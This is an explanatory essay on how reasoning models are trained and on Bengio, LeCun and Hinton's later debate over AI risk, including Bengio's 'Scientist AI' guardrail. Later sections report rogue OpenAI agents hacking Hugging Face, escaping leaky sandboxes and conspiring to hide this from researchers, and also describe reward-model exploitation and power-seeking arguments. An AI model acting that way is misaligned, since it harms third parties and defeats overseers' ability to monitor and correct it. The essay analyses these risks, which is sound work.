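A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. It can carry out longer calculations by writing an intermediate result and then reading it as input to the next step. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to writing down one's working in a hard mathematics problem. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought. By 2022 they had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved large models' answers.

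Reinforcement learning then made models much better at using these steps. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, saw the first results that made it confident of scaling such training in mid-2023, two years after the lecture. DeepSeek-AI later published a detailed recipe. It started from the version of DeepSeek-V3 that had only learned to predict text, and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic without showing it any worked solutions. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training repeated four steps:

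1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program checks the final answer against the known one, or runs the code on test cases. It also gives a reward for following the required format, but nothing judges the reasoning itself.
3. The program compares each reward r with the rewards of the whole group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
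4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. A rare success counts for more than a common one. The full rule is to maximize the average over the group of

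min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β·D

Here ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip limits how much one group of answers can change the model, and β·D is a penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it took the most common of 16 answers, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers also grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both its scores and the length of its answers jumped.

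"Deep Learning for AI" argues that rewards carry very little information, and R1-Zero's training supports this. The model produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so all the marks would fit into 0.7 megabytes. They were enough because the model had already learned a great deal from text, including many examples of mathematical reasoning. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the marks, so this type of reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. R1-Zero still made far more attempts than any student needs, which supports the lecture's criticism that reinforcement learning takes too many trials.

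R1-Zero also shows how search can work without AlphaGo's components. DeepSeek-AI left out the learned value model, partly because it is hard to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. R1-Zero instead explores alternatives within one long text, sometimes writing "wait" before going back over a step.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a few thousand readable examples and further training, and the AIME score reached 79.8%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a similar sequence as common practice, in which models train first on long worked solutions and then through reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

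The method works less well where no program can check the answer. For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek-AI used another network to score answers. It found that with longer training the model could learn to exploit that network's mistakes, so it limited training with these scores to 400 steps.

### What reasoning models can do now

By late 2026 reasoning models could solve problems much harder than those in school competitions. Li Shuiqing (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Later in September, henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that Astra had solved the one remaining problem in the set that no model had solved. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but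 not on software engineering*, reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, gave Astra a record score on its index of mathematical ability but ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time of its release. Such problems require long sequences of deliberate steps, so deep learning for system 2 tasks is no longer in its infancy, at least in mathematics. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this training because a program can often check the result.

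### Two readings of "scaling alone"

If "scaling alone" means enlarging the networks of 2021 and training them on more text in the same way, the forecast has held up. Reinforcement learning, a change in training method, raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points without changing its architecture or number of parameters. More text prediction might eventually have produced the same gain, but developers found a more efficient method before testing that possibility.

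If the forecast means that system 2 abilities would need new kinds of network, it was a poor one. Transformers and reinforcement learning both existed in 2021, and the algorithm behind R1-Zero is a simplified version of one from 2017. DeepSeek-V3 modifies the transformer, but largely to save memory and computation. Bengio and colleagues explicitly left deep reinforcement learning out of their review of recent advances, and elsewhere they discuss it mainly as a method that needs too many trials.

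Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call for new "training frameworks" as well as architectures, so a defender of their forecast could count reinforcement learning on written steps as an example. Asking a model to reason before it answers is an inductive bias of a sort, but a very weak one compared with capsules or competing modules. If any change of training method counts, the forecast could hardly have failed. Goyal and Bengio explicitly make the stronger claim that more data and computation are "important but insufficient" without additional biases. For mathematical reasoning, the evidence since then is mostly against that claim.

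GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception to the point about architecture. OpenAI used "recurrent depth" in part of the model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. A recurrent-depth network passes its vectors through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. A few days after the release, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Even if the loops account for some of Astra's ability, they reuse transformer layers and are a much smaller change than most of the lecture's proposals.

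### The quarrel with symbolic AI

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton share the goals of the older, symbolic programme: systems that break knowledge into pieces, recombine the pieces step by step, and handle abstract variables. But they want networks to do this with real-valued vectors, which keep the advantages of gradient-based learning and work with uncertain data. The text doesn't argue that hybrids of networks and symbolic programs must fail. Bengio went further in the accompanying video. He said some people believe that neural networks cannot solve certain problems and that AI must resort to the symbolic approach, but "our work suggests otherwise" (quoted in TechTalks).

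The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made the case for hybrids a year earlier in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). He was sympathetic to Bengio's work on causes and modules but thought that "stronger medicine may be needed". He wanted systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning, and internal models of who is where and what has happened. He argued that GPT-2 lacked such models. In one of his examples, the prompt said that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen.

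His most precise example is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. When trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, it copies 1111 as 1110. This happens because the learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight attached to an input that is always 0 never changes. Nothing in the training makes the network treat the last digit like the others, whereas a symbolic rule such as f(x) = x applies to every digit.

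The example still holds for that network with that training, but it is weaker evidence about a language model that has seen copying in many other settings. Marcus also predicted that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". Models that solve research problems plainly don't resemble GPT-2, but they refute his prediction only if they lack internal models, and they may have learned some from data. Their results are stronger evidence against his view that developers need to return to classical AI's explicit representations to get this far. His case is stronger for open-ended situations. He objected that the great successes of general-purpose learning came from closed domains such as Go, and mathematics with checkable answers is similarly closed.

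Whether today's systems are already hybrids depends on where the symbolic part is used. R1-Zero was trained on scores from hand-written rules and a compiler, but it answered the AIME questions without any tools, so the network did the reasoning. A model that writes a program and runs it to get an answer is a hybrid in the ordinary sense, because a symbolic system does part of the calculation. A model can also write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step by fixed logical rules. Passing this check shows that the proof is correct, but not how much the checker helped to find it. These combinations support Marcus's view that symbolic tools are valuable, though they fall well short of the architecture he proposed, with its large store of explicit knowledge. The evidence supports Bengio's claim more strongly as an account of what networks can do unaided than as an account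 of what makes the most reliable system.

Reasoning models also depart from the lecture's plan by carrying much of their reasoning from step to step in words rather than vectors. That may be changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that better text prediction and some architectural changes improve the reasoning models can do without writing it down.

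## What the article said about danger, and the authors' later views on AI risk

Since 2023 Bengio and Hinton have warned that people could lose control of AI, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. This disagreement does not appear in their joint 2021 article, "Deep Learning for AI".

### What the text contains

Bengio and colleagues write that deep learning systems trained on labels or rewards are often "brittle" outside their narrow domain, and that robustness matters greatly in medical image analysis, self-driving cars and content filtering. They mention that systems perform worse in the field than in the lab, and that they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, the tiny, deliberate changes to an image that capsule networks were meant to resist. They say these attacks work because people and networks use very different information to recognise things.

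In all these cases, a system is less competent than its designers wanted. The article uses the word "dangerous" once, in a passage on planning. There, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton suggest that quick intuition lets people guess "good or dangerous futures", where "dangerous" describes whatever the planner wants to avoid, such as losing a game of Go.

The article contains nothing about misuse, losing control of AI, or alignment, the problem of making a system do what people intend. It gives no date for human-level AI. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit generative adversarial networks with new applications in "content creation" but do not mention that the networks can also be used to fake photographs and videos.

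The article's silence on danger is weak evidence of what its authors believed, because it is a short scientific review that also leaves out deep reinforcement learning, which they call an important subject. Bengio's activities at the time are better evidence. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled reading a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that superhuman AI could threaten humanity if people do not keep control of it. From 2020 to 2022 Bengio also led a working group on responsible AI for an international body, the Global Partnership on AI, so he was working on AI's effects on society when he co-wrote the article, which does not discuss them.

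He writes that he understood Russell's argument but did not take it in emotionally. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and would probably work differently from existing systems, so safeguards would be hard to design in advance. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he describes his attitude in those years as "motivated reasoning" that let him keep doing work he loved. This account fits the article, which treats the gap between networks and people only as a set of research problems, though he may exaggerate how blind he was now that he has changed his mind.

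### What changed Bengio's mind

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found incoherent answers that seemed to confirm that deep learning was still weak at system 2 tasks. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 was then clearly better at system 2 tasks. Several researchers, including Bengio, had argued that such progress would require missing ingredients, but he thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had simply used more computation, longer training, and more or better data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence.

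The estimate also drew on Bengio's own research. He had spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that he hoped would close the system 2 gap. If scale had achieved so much without the missing ingredients, and he might soon supply them, little time seemed to remain. The later success of reasoning models supports the first part of this argument. The second part rested on unfinished work that outsiders could not assess. His view of GPT-4 was also partly a guess, because OpenAI had not published its design.

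AI's ability alone would not have alarmed Bengio, but he also saw that anyone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, and that a program called AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into an agent that acted on the internet. When he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable. By September 2026 he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

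### Scientist AI

Bengio's technical answer is an AI that explains the world but pursues no goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this "Scientist AI", and in June 2025 he founded a non-profit organisation in Montreal, LawZero, to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

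1. Software rewrites the training data as statements. A blog post that calls a drug safe becomes "this author claimed on this date that the drug is safe". Only things like direct measurements, executed computations and proven results count as facts. The aim is for the network to treat people's goals and opinions as evidence about people, instead of imitating them.
2. A network called the Predictor estimates Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true in context x. It can answer immediately, or it can first get relevant intermediate statements from another network, the Explainer, and average over them.
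3. Ordinary program code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how much more likely some specified harm would be if the system answered than if it stayed silent, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose y is "these two drugs are dangerous together", and the Explainer proposes z, "the first drug stops the liver from clearing the second". If the Predictor gives z a probability of 0.7, and gives y a probability of 0.9 if z is true and 0.1 if it is false, then in simplified form the averaged answer is

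0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The third stage measures the probability of harm in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If answering raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a system with a threshold of 2 would not answer.

Much of this design comes from Bengio's earlier research. He and his co-authors compare the immediate answer to system 1, which they call fast but potentially brittle out of distribution, and the averaged answer to system 2. The intermediate statements are variables that people can put into words, like those he and Goyal recommended in 2020. Causal models now help to define "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing that happens after the system gives an answer can influence what it learns. Training a chatbot on human approval breaks this rule, because it favours answers for their effect on the person who rates them.

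Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For harmful answers to pass the third-stage check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible networks do this, and the training never rewards it. If a deception needed 40 independent errors, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of it arising by accident would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors in a real network are seldom independent, since one flaw in what it has learned can affect thousands of answers, so the argument depends heavily on the assumptions about how training behaves.

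The proof does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or harm from honest mistakes. Someone could also build the Predictor into an agent. The rest of the argument depends on the first stage, which is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, and in September it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. As of late 2026, the case for Scientist AI is therefore almost entirely theoretical.

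### Hinton: fewer connections, more knowledge

Hinton's change of mind concerns the article's passing remark that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are "still tiny compared with the number of synapses in the human brain". By a common estimate, the brain has 100 trillion synapses, or about 570 for each GPT-3 parameter. In 2021 the comparison suggested that networks had a long way to grow.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he drew a more worrying conclusion from the same gap, that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports him saying that language models have far fewer connections than people but know a thousand times as much. If that were true of GPT-3, it would have about 570,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person.

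The figure of a thousand is rough and covers only the kind of knowledge found in text. A person's synapses also store how to walk, recognise faces and catch a ball. "Deep Learning for AI" says that networks need too many examples, which is compatible with this argument because it concerns a different kind of efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 tokens of training text for each parameter, whereas a person who lives to 70 has about 45,000 synapses for every second of life. Backpropagation may be better than the brain at storing a great deal of experience in few connections, though the brain learns better from little experience.

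Hinton's second point was that digital systems can share what they learn. Developers can run many copies of one network on different data and average the changes that each copy calculates for every weight:

w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where gᵢ is the gradient from copy i. Every copy then benefits from data that only one of them has seen. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. They have to use language, which Bengio puts at 39 bits per second for speech. At that rate it would take about 2,300 years to recite GPT-3's parameters at 16 bits each, while a network link that carries 100 billion bits per second could send them in 28 seconds. Much of that information may be redundant, and chatbots generally don't update their weights while they talk to users, so the advantage applies mainly during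 training. Even so, it gives digital systems a way of learning from far more experience than any person could have.

Besides these arguments about ability, Hinton has one about control. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a system that can set its own subgoals will tend to seek power. He still held this view in September 2026, when he spoke at a closed briefing for US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example from Hinton's interview with the *Atlantic* that month. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that its users wanted less carbon dioxide for people's benefit.

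The example shows that greater intelligence could keep a system from misunderstanding instructions. Hinton worries more that even a benevolent system might take control because that is the easiest way to get things done, and greater intelligence would not prevent this. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and he compares good regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake.

### LeCun: scale is still not enough

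LeCun still holds the article's view of scaling and has founded a start-up, AMI Labs, based on it. In November 2025, he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). By April 2026, AMI Labs had announced raising over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

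AMI Labs is building world models. A world model takes the current state s and a possible action a, and predicts the next state s′ = f(s, a). A robot with a good model could simulate sequences of actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. This work combines two of the article's aims, learning from unlabeled video and predicting the effects of interventions. LeCun still argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from text.

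He told the audience at Brown that most AI agents could not predict the results of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous". But he regards the agents' faults as engineering problems.

In October 2026 LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. In the best known of these, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He also called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded", and said that warnings of extinction needlessly frightened the public.

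### LeCun's arguments and Bengio's replies

LeCun does not think human-level AI is close. He said at Brown that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path towards it, and that AI had proved harder than expected for 70 years. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that progress was gradual and that an AI takeover was science fiction.

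Bengio had answered similar arguments in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, after many debates with LeCun. He accepts that human-level AI may need new breakthroughs, but says that nobody can be sure they are far away and that laws and treaties can take decades. He argues that an AI could be dangerous without having every human ability. If it matched the best AI researchers, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies and greatly speed up further progress.

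LeCun's historical point is good evidence that machines will take a long time to match people at everything, particularly physical tasks, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. In Seoul he named mathematics and software development as exceptions to his claim that current AI only reproduces human knowledge, and AI research relies heavily on both. Even so, hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, so progress would not speed up in proportion to their number.

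LeCun told Forlini that the rogue agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were leaky. Sandboxes are isolated environments meant to contain agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces such behaviour to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who pursue goals, and reinforcement learning then makes them more likely to repeat whatever earned rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so more capable agents should misbehave more seriously unless developers change how they train these agents. Bengio presents this account as a set of hypotheses.

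The two explanations are compatible, since a leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out and training may explain why they tried. But LeCun's claim that they only did as they were told is hard to reconcile with Hinton's description of the Hugging Face attack. As Ma reports it, OpenAI had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but they also conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. OpenAI later disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. This makes "totally preventable" sound too confident, though it doesn't prove that good containment would fail, since those safeguards may have been poor.

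LeCun said in Seoul that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, and that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Bengio replies that nobody can write a complete list of what an AI must not do. He argues that a capable system that cannot easily achieve its goal within the rules will search for loopholes, much as a company's lawyers look for technically legal ways to make a profit. He adds that companies under pressure to make money have often neglected public safety.

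The comparison with jets also supports Bengio's case. He cites the US aviation regulator as a model of flexible oversight. Aircraft are safe partly because manufacturers must satisfy regulators before selling them, which is close to what Hinton wants for AI. But aviation also became safer because investigators learned from crashes. Learning from accidents would work for most of the failures LeCun has in mind, but not for a first failure that left people unable to correct the system.

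LeCun says that people who warn of disaster have an agenda, a charge he directs at effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety. Bengio similarly says that opponents of regulation often have a financial interest in faster development. Both men have interests of their own, though such interests don't determine whether an argument is sound. LeCun's AMI Labs will do better if investors believe that language models are a dead end, and Bengio used his open letter to recruit for LawZero.

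LeCun and Bengio also disagree about who has the burden of proof. LeCun treats extinction as a fantasy until someone shows how existing systems could cause it. Bengio thinks the stakes are so high that people should demand very strong evidence of safety before they stop worrying. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however small. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. He admits that such numbers are only informed guesses, and researchers have no record of similar events to check them against. But a society that took even a 1% chance seriously would spend a great deal to reduce it. LeCun therefore needs to show that the risk is negligible, and he can't do that just by arguing that human-level AI is far off.
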